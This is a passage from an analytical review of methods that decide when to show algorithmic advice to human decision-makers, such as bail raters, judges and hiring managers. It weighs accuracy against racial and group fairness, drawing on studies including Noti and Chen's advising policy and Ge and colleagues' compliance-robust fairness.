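| Images | Number | Groups compared | Overall score | Score adjusted for group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 9,948 | Men and women | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms | 5,152 | Patients up to 55 and over 55 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
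| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 370,955 | White and non-white patients | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Both scores average over different levels of clinician involvement. On a fourth set, 222,793 chest X-rays compared by sex, the adjusted score was 93.5.

The system's lead over other methods came mainly from higher overall accuracy. On the chest X-rays compared by race, adjusting for gaps between groups lowered the system's score by 0.8 points, but lowered the score of the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues by only 0.1. The system probably did better for both groups, but it did not make their results more alike. Zhang and colleagues show results by group only for skin lesions, where specialised models generally did better than one fair model for both men and women.

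For mammograms, the researchers simulated a clinician who was 92% accurate for patients up to 55 and 98% accurate for older ones, so some of the inequality came from the simulation itself. If several clinicians have labelled an image, the system uses one of their labels at random, so the study does not test whether choosing a particular clinician makes decisions fairer.

### The cost to the people who get the cases

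Sending cases to the least biased people can give them more work. In the simulated moderation team, only five of the 20 moderators were more accurate on African-American English than on other posts. If each post went to one moderator who was more accurate on its dialect, those five would handle 36% of the posts, about 1.7 times as many each as their colleagues. Keswani and colleagues expect native speakers of a dialect to judge it better, so the extra work could fall largely on moderators from the group the system is meant to protect.

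Even with a limit on the number of cases, some people can get harder work than others. Alves and colleagues warn that an assignment system could give the most skilled analyst the hardest cases, lowering that analyst's measured performance and making others look better. In the example with two caseworkers, the first is better on every kind of case, and random assignment would give them accuracies of 87.5% and 72.5%. The best assignment gives both an accuracy of 85%, so a manager who used those figures to decide promotions would see no difference between them.

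Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, to compare people fairly and see whether their accuracy has changed. In the example, assigning 10% of cases at random would lower overall accuracy from 85% to 84.5%. Only group B would see a drop in accuracy, to 83.75%. Group A's accuracy would rise slightly because the better caseworker would now see some of its cases.

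## Advising a person only when the advice is likely to help

Most of the methods so far take some decisions away from people or choose which person makes them. Many courts and hospitals would not accept either. An *advising policy* leaves every decision with the person and controls only whether that person sees the model's prediction.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) question the usual practice of showing people the prediction every time. They reanalyzed data from one of Green and Chen's earlier experiments, in which people estimated a defendant's risk before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. People's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made their answer worse.

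### Estimating first, then perhaps seeing the advice

Noti and Chen designed a system that handles each case in four steps:

1. The person reads a description of the defendant and estimates the chance, to the nearest 10%, that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial.
2. A risk algorithm makes its own estimate from the same description, without race and gender.
3. The advising policy takes the description and both estimates, and predicts whether the algorithm's estimate is the more accurate one. The policy is a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.
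4. If the algorithm's estimate seems likely enough to be better, the person sees it and can revise the first estimate or keep it. Otherwise the first estimate stands and the person moves on to the next case.

To train the policy, the researchers used 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, who had each assessed 25 defendants without seeing the algorithm's estimate. They labelled a prediction "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant did, and "do not advise" otherwise. A third got the label "advise". The researchers then enlarged the data to 81,058 examples by adding copies of defendants with slightly changed ages and simulating more predictions that followed the pattern of the real ones. They set the cutoff at 42% so that the policy would advise people about as often as the algorithm had been more accurate than they were.

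### Testing the timing of advice

The experiment used 1,096 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who each assessed 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions. Courts had released all of these defendants before trial, so the outcomes were known. Participants earned more for accurate predictions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. Some never saw the algorithm's estimate, and some always saw it after making their own. Others saw it at random times or at times set by the learned policy. In the fifth condition, "perfect timing", the system used the true outcome to show the estimate exactly when it was more accurate than the participant's. No real policy could do this, but the condition shows how much improving the timing could help.

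The main measure was the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if the defendant does not. To count false positives and false negatives, the researchers treated predictions above 30% as high-risk.

| | No advice | Random advice | Constant advice | Learned advice | Perfect timing |
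|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices about whether to advise | 52.5% | 58.4% | 42.0% | 74.1% | 100% |
| Quadratic score | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Advice followed exactly | – | 68.3% | 30.5% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| False positive rate | 52.6% | 39.4% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| False negative rate | 36.3% | 43.6% | 41.8% | 51.4% | 37.5% |
| Racial disparity index | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.138 |

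The learned policy gave advice in 37% of cases. About 65% of that advice was more accurate than the participant's first estimate, compared with 42% of constant advice. Participants with learned advice scored significantly higher than those with constant advice, but only by 0.011. Random advice did worse than constant advice, so advising less often was not enough to improve predictions.

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly higher than people with learned advice. On a linear score, which uses the distance without squaring it, people with learned advice scored 0.622, compared with about 0.60 for the algorithm. Noti and Chen therefore describe the two as equally accurate overall. When the advice was perfectly timed, people did clearly better than the algorithm on both scores.

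### How people respond to rare and constant advice

People followed advice much more often when they did not get it every time, which Noti and Chen call the *scarcity effect*. In the random condition, participants who received advice less often were more likely to adopt it exactly (a correlation of −0.23) and moved further towards it (−0.29).

However, the frequency of advice was not completely random, because the system gave no advice whenever a participant's estimate matched the algorithm's. People who often agreed with the algorithm therefore received less advice, and they may have been more willing to follow it anyway.

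The wording of the messages may also have contributed to the large gap between learned and constant advice. Participants given learned advice read that their prediction was "likely to have high error", while those given constant advice did not. This wording cannot explain the whole gap, since participants in the random condition saw a neutral message and still followed 68.3% of the advice.

A newer experiment suggests that the scarcity effect depends on the person. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people AI advice on personal finance decisions, either every time or only some of the time. Selective advice made people who considered themselves experts, though they were not necessarily professionals, more likely to accept it, and tended to make others less likely to. The self-described experts seemed to welcome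 the breaks because they found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. The system withheld advice at random, so the experiment tested only how people react to selective advice, not how well a policy chooses when to give it.

*When not to help* (2025) uses a similar idea in a simulation where frequent advice makes a person less engaged. The simulated person was right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The simulation assumes this loss of engagement, so it cannot show that real people would react the same way.

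Constant advice also changed how people made their own estimates. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. Only 2.2% of first estimates were zero with constant advice, compared with 11.0% with learned advice. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates seem to have copied its patterns, including its avoidance of zero, which made them less accurate.

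Some of what people learned was useful. Their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases with learned advice, 58.0% with constant advice and 52.5% with none. The improvement was weaker when measured against what defendants actually did. People also have to learn when to trust a model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that people can learn this from fewer cases if the model's confidence is in line with their own.

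Withholding advice can also affect decisions. In the test by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed when a message told them that the AI had withheld a prediction. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference reliably, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians. The system also used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and a learned policy would not have access to them.

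Noti and Chen's system largely avoids this problem because people give their first estimate before they know whether they will receive advice. If they receive none, that estimate is final, so not receiving advice cannot change their decision. However, people must first assess every case unaided, which a busy clinic may not have time for.

### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

Compared with always giving advice, the learned policy cut the false positive rate from 38.0% to 22.9% but raised the false negative rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. Under the learned policy, people therefore gave low-risk ratings to about half of the defendants who later violated their release terms.

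The way the researchers labelled the training data probably explains part of this. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 40% and the algorithm estimates it correctly. If the person says 60%, the algorithm's estimate is closer whenever the defendant complies, which is 60% of the time, so a well-trained policy shows it. If the person says 20%, the algorithm's estimate is closer only when the defendant violates, which is 40% of the time. This is just below the 42% cutoff, so the policy does not show the estimate and the person still underestimates the risk. Showing it would have raised the person's expected quadratic score from 0.72 to 0.76.

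Since most defendants comply, a policy trained on such labels tends to correct people when they are too harsh but not when they are too lenient. A designer could avoid this by training the policy to predict how much the advice would improve the score, instead of how often the algorithm would be closer than the person.

### Errors by race

Noti and Chen also compared errors for Black and white defendants. The table shows the two conditions for which they report exact rates.

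| | Constant advice | Learned advice |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45.6% | 31.9% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 29.7% | 13.2% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 51.3% | 54.8% |

Their disparity index combines the two gaps:

share of defendants who comply × (Black false positive rate − white false positive rate) + share who violate × (white false negative rate − Black false negative rate)

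The index is positive when errors favour white defendants. It treats a low rating as good for the defendant even when the rating is wrong, so a higher false negative rate for white defendants counts as an advantage for them. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so an index of zero doesn't guarantee equalized odds.

The index was similar with learned advice (0.145) and constant advice (0.152), but the underlying gaps in error rates differed. Moving from constant to learned advice cut the gap in false negative rates from 12.7 to 5.0 percentage points, mainly because people rated more of the Black defendants who went on to violate their release terms as low-risk. The gap in false positive rates grew from 15.9 to 18.7 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. Defendants of both races who did not violate their release terms were wrongly rated high-risk less often with learned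 advice, but the chance of this error was 2.4 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, up from 1.5 times with constant advice.

The algorithm alone had the highest index, even though participants were shown the defendant's race and the algorithm was not. Learned advice thus made people about as accurate as the algorithm, with less inequality.

People without advice had the lowest index, at 0.094, but were the least accurate. They rated more than half of harmless defendants as high-risk, and their errors were harsher on Black defendants. A harmless Black defendant was therefore much less likely to be wrongly rated high-risk with learned advice than without it, even though overall disparity was greater with advice.

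With constant advice, participants moved on average 35% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate that was higher than their own when the defendant was Black, compared with 27% when the defendant was white. Noti and Chen did not find this difference with learned advice.

All these results concern risk ratings by online workers, not decisions by judges. If a judge detained only defendants rated above 60% risk, for example, the same ratings would produce different error rates.

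### When accurate advice does not help

A policy that gives advice whenever the algorithm is more accurate can still fail to improve decisions, because the person may ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* therefore proposes a different test. The value of showing a prediction is

person's error rate without it − person's error rate with it

and the best policy shows predictions in the cases where this value is highest and above zero, up to a set number of cases. To estimate the value, the researchers need each past case to have a decision from someone who saw the prediction and a decision from someone who did not. The resulting policy suits an average person and does not require a first estimate.

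In a test on 1,000 emails, people had to tell fraud from genuine messages. Seeing the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. A policy that showed predictions for the emails the model found hardest never did better than showing nothing, because predictions don't necessarily help with hard cases. The learned policy raised accuracy to about 81% when limited to showing predictions for 30% of the emails.

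These figures came from combining decisions that the researchers already had, so they also ran two live studies with 545 participants. For some participants, the policy determined when predictions appeared, while others asked for predictions themselves. The policy led to higher accuracy in naming objects in blurred images, 80% against 77%, but accuracy on emails did not differ significantly. People followed the email predictions 96% of the time when they had asked for them and 85% when the policy determined the timing, which may have cancelled out the benefit of better timing.

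Another difficulty in real courts is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can largely overcome this problem. Their trial covered bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released a defendant without payment or required cash bail. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of the hearings.

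The judge makes an error by releasing someone who then fails, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have failed. The number of errors is therefore

2 × (released defendants who fail) + (defendants given cash bail) − (all defendants who would fail if released)

Nobody can observe how many defendants would fail if all were released. But because the judge saw the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, this number should be about the same with and without advice, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared. For example, if advice reduces the number of released defendants who fail from 10 to 8 per 100 cases and raises the number given cash bail from 25 to 27, it reduces errors by two per 100 cases.

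Ben-Michael and colleagues use this comparison to learn in which kinds of cases to show the judge a recommendation. Across the whole trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge could not, but seeing it did not significantly improve accuracy. An advising policy could therefore help only if the recommendation improved decisions in some kinds of cases and worsened them in others.

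### What a fairness term would have to include

Noti and Chen trained their policy only for accuracy, and its effect on racial disparity was a by-product. A designer who wanted to limit disparity could borrow the form of Charusaie and Samadi's rule and show the advice when

expected reduction in errors − *k* × expected increase in disparity

is above zero, where *k* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap.

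Estimating the second term requires knowing how the advice changes people's decisions about each group. The algorithm's error rates are not enough, because the same advice can affect decisions about different groups differently. In the Dane County trial, Imai, Jiang and colleagues found tentative signs that the risk score helped the judge avoid needlessly harsh decisions about women at every level of risk, but that it made decisions about high-risk men stricter.

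The term can also prevent useful advice from being given. For example, an unaided judge might detain 50% of each of two equal-sized groups of harmless defendants, while advice might lower this false positive rate to 30% in group A but only to 45% in group B.

| When the judge sees the advice | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
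| Always | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Half of group A's cases, all of group B's | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

If the court limited the gap to five points, the best policy would withhold helpful advice in half of group A's cases. The judge would detain more harmless people from group A, and nobody in group B would benefit. Withholding advice because of a defendant's group would also raise the same legal problems as using group membership to choose who decides. It would be better to find out why the advice helps group B so little.

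The trial data also limit which disparities a court could include. The court can compare the share of each group given cash bail because it records those decisions. But a group's false positive rate depends on how many of its members would fail if released, which is unknown. That number cancels out when the court compares the same group with and without advice, but not when it compares two groups.

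### Designing recommendations around the person's response

A designer can also change the content of the advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) study algorithms that can recommend yes, recommend no or give no recommendation. They assume that a person either follows a recommendation or decides as they would have without one.

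Under this assumption, a recommendation to hire matters only for applicants the manager would otherwise reject but will hire if advised to. The designer should therefore ask how good those applicants are, not how good all applicants with the same recorded facts are.

They tested this idea with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm saw only a personality type from A to E. All the engineers were good, along with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The best possible decisions using either piece of information alone would have been right 76% of the time.

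| Type of recommendation | Hire | Do not hire | No recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | A to E | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Predictive, with silence | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with silence | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of each type. It recommended hiring type E because that type included many engineers, but participants already knew that engineers were good. The complementary algorithm left out engineers and considered only the applicants participants were unsure about. Most of the applicants in sales and communications who were type E were bad, so it recommended rejecting type E.

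Participants did best with the complementary recommendations, although they went against them more often (25.6% of the time) than they went against the predictive ones (19.7%). In many of these cases, they correctly decided to hire engineers. How often people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of how well they and an algorithm work together.

Staying silent on types B and C helped when the recommendations were predictive but not when they were complementary. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 given complementary recommendations and silence on those two types. Real participants were less consistent when left to decide alone, and 376 of the 961 who received recommendations misunderstood something about their algorithm. A simpler set of recommendations may have suited them better.

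The designers of this experiment knew exactly what participants could see and what it meant. An employer seldom knows this about its managers, so McLaughlin and Spiess also propose a rule that learns from past mistakes. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it works as follows for each kind of applicant:

- If at least half of those the manager rejected unaided were good, recommend hiring.
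- If at least half of those the manager hired unaided were bad, recommend rejecting.
- If neither is true, stay silent, and if both are true, choose the recommendation that promises the larger improvement.

The rule is safe if the manager is at least as likely to follow a recommendation when the manager's own decision is wrong as when it is right. If the manager is more likely to follow it when wrong, the algorithm can give advice more often. In the hiring experiment, 43% of the type A applicants whom unaided participants hired were bad. This is below the basic rule's threshold of one-half, so the algorithm would give no advice about this type. If participants were at least twice as likely to follow advice when they were wrong, the threshold would fall to one-third, and the algorithm would recommend rejecting type A.

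The experiment did not divide applicants into social groups, but a biased manager could easily violate the assumption behind the rule. If a manager often rejects good applicants from one group, the rule will send the manager more recommendations to hire them. A prejudiced manager may ignore those recommendations while following those favouring other applicants.

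## Recommendations that stay fair when people follow only some of them

The best recommendations depend on which ones people will follow. The complementary recommendations of McLaughlin and Spiess, for example, suit people who ignore advice about engineers and follow the rest. But a designer seldom knows in advance which recommendations people will follow, and this may differ by group. In *Rethinking Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Ge, Bastani and Bastani therefore looked for recommendations that cannot make decisions less fair, whichever ones people follow.

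### How a fair algorithm can widen a gap

Suppose a lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and 60% in group 0. Algorithm X would approve 90% of these applicants in both groups, and algorithm Y would approve 70% in both. Each algorithm satisfies equal opportunity on its own. The table shows each group's true positive rate, and the gap between the two rates, when the lender follows an algorithm for only some groups.

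| Lender follows the algorithm for | Algorithm X | Gap | Algorithm Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group 1 only | 0.9 and 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Group 0 only | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 |

Algorithm X approves more good applicants than the lender in both groups, but it widens the gap if the lender follows it only for group 1. Algorithm Y can never widen the gap, but it would turn down some creditworthy applicants from group 1 whom the lender now approves. An algorithm that approved 80% in both groups would also never widen the gap, and it would not require turning down those applicants.

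People follow recommendations selectively. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice.

A decision-maker can have a reason to treat groups differently without being prejudiced. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, studied a rational decision-maker who sees a classifier's output and the person's group. They proved that if the classifier satisfies equalized odds, this decision-maker has a reason to treat the groups differently, unless the groups have nearly the same rate of the outcome or the recorded facts predict the outcome perfectly.

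Suppose a tool flags 80% of defendants who would reoffend and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Morgan and Pass cite reoffending rates of 56% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants in the COMPAS data. At those rates, a flagged Black defendant has an 84% chance of reoffending and a flagged white defendant has a 74% chance. A judge who detains only defendants with more than an 80% chance of reoffending would follow the flag for Black defendants and ignore it for white ones. The judge's false positive rate would then be 20% for Black defendants and zero for white defendants, although the tool's rates are equal.

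In one-off decisions, following only some recommendations is less likely to harm accuracy than fairness. If an algorithm is more accurate than the person on every kind of case, following it on only some kinds still raises average accuracy. But if this improves decisions for only one group, it can widen the gap between groups.

In a series of linked decisions, following only some recommendations can reduce accuracy too. A treatment plan might begin with a drug that helps only if the doctor later adds a second one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) proved in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that even rare departures from such a plan can produce results far worse than either the full plan or the doctor's usual practice. They assume how often the person follows advice, then compute the recommendations that work best at that rate. Ge and colleagues don't need to assume a rate, but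 their recommendations only have to avoid increasing the disparity.

### Three conditions for safety

Ge and colleagues sort cases into kinds by their recorded facts. For each kind of case in each group, the person says yes with some probability, and the algorithm recommends its own probability. The person's probabilities make up the human policy. The person may follow the algorithm on any set of these kinds and ignore it on the others. Disparity is the gap between the groups' average probabilities of a yes, counting only people who deserve one. Group 1 is the group the person favours.

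They call recommendations *compliance-robustly fair* if no pattern of following can make this gap larger than it was when the person decided alone. Their theorem states that recommendations have this property exactly when they meet three conditions:

- For every kind of case in group 0, the algorithm's probability of a yes is at least as high as the person's.
- For every kind of case in group 1, the algorithm's probability is no higher than the person's.
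- The algorithm's own gap, if the person followed it every time, is no larger than the person's gap.

If any of these conditions is dropped, some pattern of following the algorithm can make decisions less fair. The lender above approves 0.8 of good applicants in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0. If an algorithm approved 0.5 in both groups, the lender could follow it for group 0 only, and the gap would grow to 0.3. Algorithm X approves more good applicants in group 1 than the lender does, so following it for group 1 only would also widen the gap. An algorithm that approved 0.65 in group 1 and 0.95 in group 0 would avoid both problems, but always following it would create a gap of 0.3 in favor of group 0.

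Together, these conditions keep decisions fair whichever recommendations the lender follows. Group 1's rate is at most 0.8 and group 0's is at least 0.6, so the gap in favour of group 1 is at most 0.2. A gap in favour of group 0 is largest when the lender follows every recommendation, and the limit on the algorithm's own gap covers that case.

The conditions have to hold for each kind of case because an average can hide a harmful recommendation. Suppose group 0 contains two equally common kinds of good applicant, and the lender approves 60% of each. An algorithm recommends approving 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Following the algorithm for both kinds would raise the group's average approval rate to 70%, but following it only for the second kind would lower the average to 55%.

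If a person's decisions have no gap, the only safe algorithm is an exact copy of that person's own policy, because any other algorithm could open a gap if the person followed only some of its recommendations. The method therefore cannot help someone who is fair but often wrong.

Ge and colleagues also proved that recommendations that are fair under demographic parity or equalized odds can lead to unfair decisions when people follow only some of them, so switching to either definition of fairness does not remove the problem.

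### Finding the most accurate safe recommendations

Many algorithms meet the three conditions, including one that simply repeats the person's decisions. To find the most useful, Ge and colleagues minimise the algorithm's prediction loss within those conditions. Let *H*(*x*, *g*) be the person's probability of a yes for a case with recorded facts *x* in group *g*, and let *A*(*x*, *g*) be the algorithm's. The problem is to choose *A* to

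minimise loss(*A*)

subject to

gap(*A*) ≤ gap(*H*)

*A*(*x*, 0) ≥ *H*(*x*, 0) for every *x*

*A*(*x*, 1) ≤ *H*(*x*, 1) for every *x*

With a loss such as squared error, standard software can solve this quickly. An even simpler method often works. The designer finds the most accurate probability for each kind of case, ignoring fairness, then uses it wherever the conditions allow and copies the person everywhere else. The table shows four invented kinds of case.

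| Kind of case | Person | Most accurate | Safe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, person too strict | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, person too lenient | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group 0, person too strict | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group 0, person too lenient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The algorithm can correct only half of the person's mistakes here, those that favour group 1 or harm group 0. If the two kinds within each group are equally common among people who deserve a yes, the person's gap is 0.30 and the algorithm's is 0.10, so the recommendations meet all three conditions. If copying and correcting had produced a gap in favour of group 0 that was larger than the person's own, the designer would have had to partly undo some corrections.

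Ge and colleagues proved that the best safe algorithm is more accurate than the person whenever the person has some gap and makes at least one correctable mistake. Most real decision-makers would meet both conditions, but the improvement may be small.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) pursues a harder goal, for accuracy rather than fairness. It looks for a single risk score that is the best possible one for every doctor, whichever patients each doctor uses it on. If doctors can choose those patients arbitrarily, the score must be the best one for every possible subset of patients, and no realistic amount of data is enough to learn that. The task becomes manageable if doctors follow simple habits, such as ignoring the score for patients over a certain age. Ge and colleagues need no such restriction because they only compare the outcome with what the person would have done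 alone, which helps explain why their safe recommendations are so easy to compute.

### Random choices, half-measures and estimation errors

Real people sometimes follow an algorithm on one case and ignore it on another of the same kind. The theorem still holds if people follow the algorithm at random, with a probability that depends on the recorded facts and the group. It also holds if they are more likely to follow recommendations close to their own view.

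People can also move part of the way towards a recommendation. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found in three experiments that people tend to take a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, even when they have private information that should change the weights. The theorem still holds when people average in this way, because the result always lies between the two predictions.

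An ordinary fair algorithm can make decisions less fair if people give its recommendations more weight for one group than for another. Suppose the lender moves halfway towards algorithm X for group 1 but only a tenth of the way for group 0. The approval rates become 0.85 for group 1 and 0.63 for group 0, and the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.22.

The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the human policy exactly, when in practice the designer has to estimate it from past decisions. If every estimated probability is within *ε* of the truth, each group's average is wrong by at most *ε*, so the gap between them is wrong by at most 2*ε*. This error can enter twice, once in estimating the person's own gap and once in estimating the gap after the person has seen the recommendations. The guarantee then becomes

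final gap ≤ person's gap + 4*ε*

With a gap of 0.20 and *ε* = 0.02, the final gap could reach 0.28. This bound is a worst case, but *ε* must be at least as large as the largest error for any kind of case, and estimates for rare kinds may be very inaccurate.

### When safety, fairness and accuracy conflict

A designer might want recommendations that are safe no matter which ones the person follows, satisfy equal opportunity on their own, and are at least as accurate as the person. Ge and colleagues proved that it is sometimes impossible to meet all three requirements.

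In a version of their example, applicants are split evenly between two groups, and the lender's only recorded fact about each applicant is their group. In group 1, 90% would repay, compared with 10% in group 0. The loss is the average squared difference between the probability of approval and the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap | Loss |
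|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.091 |
| Most accurate algorithm | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.090 |
| Most accurate algorithm with no gap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The most accurate algorithm is safe because it raises group 0's probability, leaves group 1's unchanged and has a smaller gap than the lender. But its gap is still 0.80. Each group has only one kind of case, so equal opportunity requires the same probability for everyone. The best such probability, 0.50, nearly triples the lender's loss. An algorithm that uses it is also safe, so the conflict here is between fairness and accuracy. The lender is already close to the most accurate policy, and that policy is very unequal.

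All three properties are compatible if the most accurate algorithm satisfies equal opportunity without adjustment. Ge and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and suggest that a designer who wants to improve both fairness and accuracy may do better with an algorithm that is safe and accurate but unfair on its own.

This advice makes sense for a tool that people can overrule, because the final decisions are what matter. It is harder to accept in the example, where the recommended algorithm would leave almost the whole gap in place. A lender that wanted equal chances for creditworthy applicants would do better to collect more information about all applicants, so that it could recognise the 10% of group 0 who would repay.

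### A simulation of sentencing in Virginia

Ge and colleagues tested their method on records from Virginia, where a risk assessment tool has advised judges statewide since July 2002 in felony larceny, fraud and drug cases. The tool identifies low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison or jail. The data cover 22,433 sentencing events from 2000 to 2004. The researchers used the 15,106 that came before the tool to learn how each judge decided without it, and the 7,327 from 2003 and 2004 to evaluate the algorithms.

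The judges had not recorded their opinions of each defendant's risk, so the researchers inferred them from the sentences. They assumed a judge saw a defendant as low-risk if the state's guidelines recommended more than a year in prison and the judge gave at most six months in jail, or if the guidelines recommended jail and the judge imposed no time. A model then estimated how likely each judge was to make such a reduction for any given defendant. A second model used the later records to estimate when each judge followed the tool.

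The correct answer was whether the defendant avoided another felony conviction for three years after release. Unlike bail records, these contained nearly every outcome, because more than 99% of eligible defendants had left custody before 2010.

They then simulated what 170 judges would have done with three new algorithms. The first maximized accuracy, the second did so while satisfying equal opportunity, and the third was compliance-robustly fair. In each case, they compared the disparity between Black and white defendants in the combined decisions with the disparity in the judge's estimated decisions without any tool.

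| Algorithm | Judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
| Conventionally fair | 14% |
| Compliance-robustly fair | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount |

The conventionally fair algorithm improved accuracy and fairness on average but made 27% of judges less accurate. The robust algorithm improved both for almost every judge. Ge and colleagues attribute its two small failures to estimation errors, which the bound of 4*ε* allows for.

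The decisions of 21 judges became less fair under the other algorithms, which were the most accurate one, the conventionally fair one and a reconstruction of Virginia's actual tool. When an algorithm was more lenient than the judge would have been, these judges followed it more often for white defendants than for Black ones. They could not do this with the robust algorithm, because it was never more lenient than the judge towards a white defendant.

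The effect was strongest for women in their forties who had earlier convictions, faced drug charges and would go to prison under the guidelines. For white defendants in this group, the robust algorithm imitated the judge's decisions.

The simulation's main assumption is that judges would have followed each new algorithm in the same kinds of case in which they followed the old tool. They could easily have trusted a different tool more or less. The figures of 54% and 14% depend on this assumption, and so does how much the robust algorithm would have helped, since judges who ignored the algorithm would have decided as before. The robust algorithm's guarantee does not depend on the assumption.

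Judges have room to respond differently. In the 2025 fiscal year, they gave an alternative punishment to 49.3% of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

Another weakness is how the simulation infers what judges thought. A judge may shorten a sentence because the defendant is young, or refuse to shorten it because the crime was serious, regardless of the risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety from the actual tool, partly because judges departed from it in ways that suggested other aims. If a judge regards many defendants as low-risk but shortens few sentences, the simulation underestimates that judge's accuracy and overestimates the algorithms' improvements.

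The earlier records also contain fewer than 90 cases per judge on average, so the model has to estimate each judge's behavior largely from how the others behaved.

### Objections to the guarantee

The guarantee compares the final decisions only with the existing human policy. If a judge detains harmless Black defendants twice as often as harmless white ones and ignores the algorithm, the disparity doesn't change. The conditions also allow an equally large disparity in the opposite direction. A court that must keep disparity below five percentage points would therefore need another method unless its judges already met the limit.

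The ban on raising group 1's scores does more direct harm. If a judge wrongly regards a white defendant as dangerous, the robust algorithm repeats the judge's mistake, and the defendant may go to prison for no good reason, with no benefit to any Black defendant. The algorithm also cannot warn a judge who underestimates the risk a Black defendant poses, although it can give the same warning about a white defendant.

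*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises *levelling down*, which means reducing a disparity by taking something valuable from the better-off group without helping the worse-off group. The ban differs slightly because it withholds a benefit that the person was not going to give anyway. But the paper's main objection still applies, because the ban improves only equality.

Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how likely judges are to comply selectively. If they would follow lenient advice equally often for both groups, correcting all of their mistakes would spare more harmless people from prison. But if they would follow it mainly for white defendants, the corrections would still help those defendants but widen the racial gap. A designer could measure compliance in a pilot study before deciding whether to impose the ban, although judges' behavior might change later.

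The robust algorithm can also mislead judges. If the most accurate estimate gives a white defendant a 90% chance of staying out of trouble and the judge's own estimate is 70%, the algorithm displays 70%. A judge who took this for the best available estimate would be mistaken, and might think it independently confirmed their own estimate when the algorithm had copied it.

Because the conditions differ by group, the algorithm has to use each person's group membership, which raises the same legal problems as using it to choose who decides. The algorithm also has to depend on who is making the decision. In the simulation, each judge had a separate algorithm, so two judges could see different scores for the same defendant. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* rules out separate algorithms for individual doctors on practical and ethical grounds, and the same concerns apply to judges.

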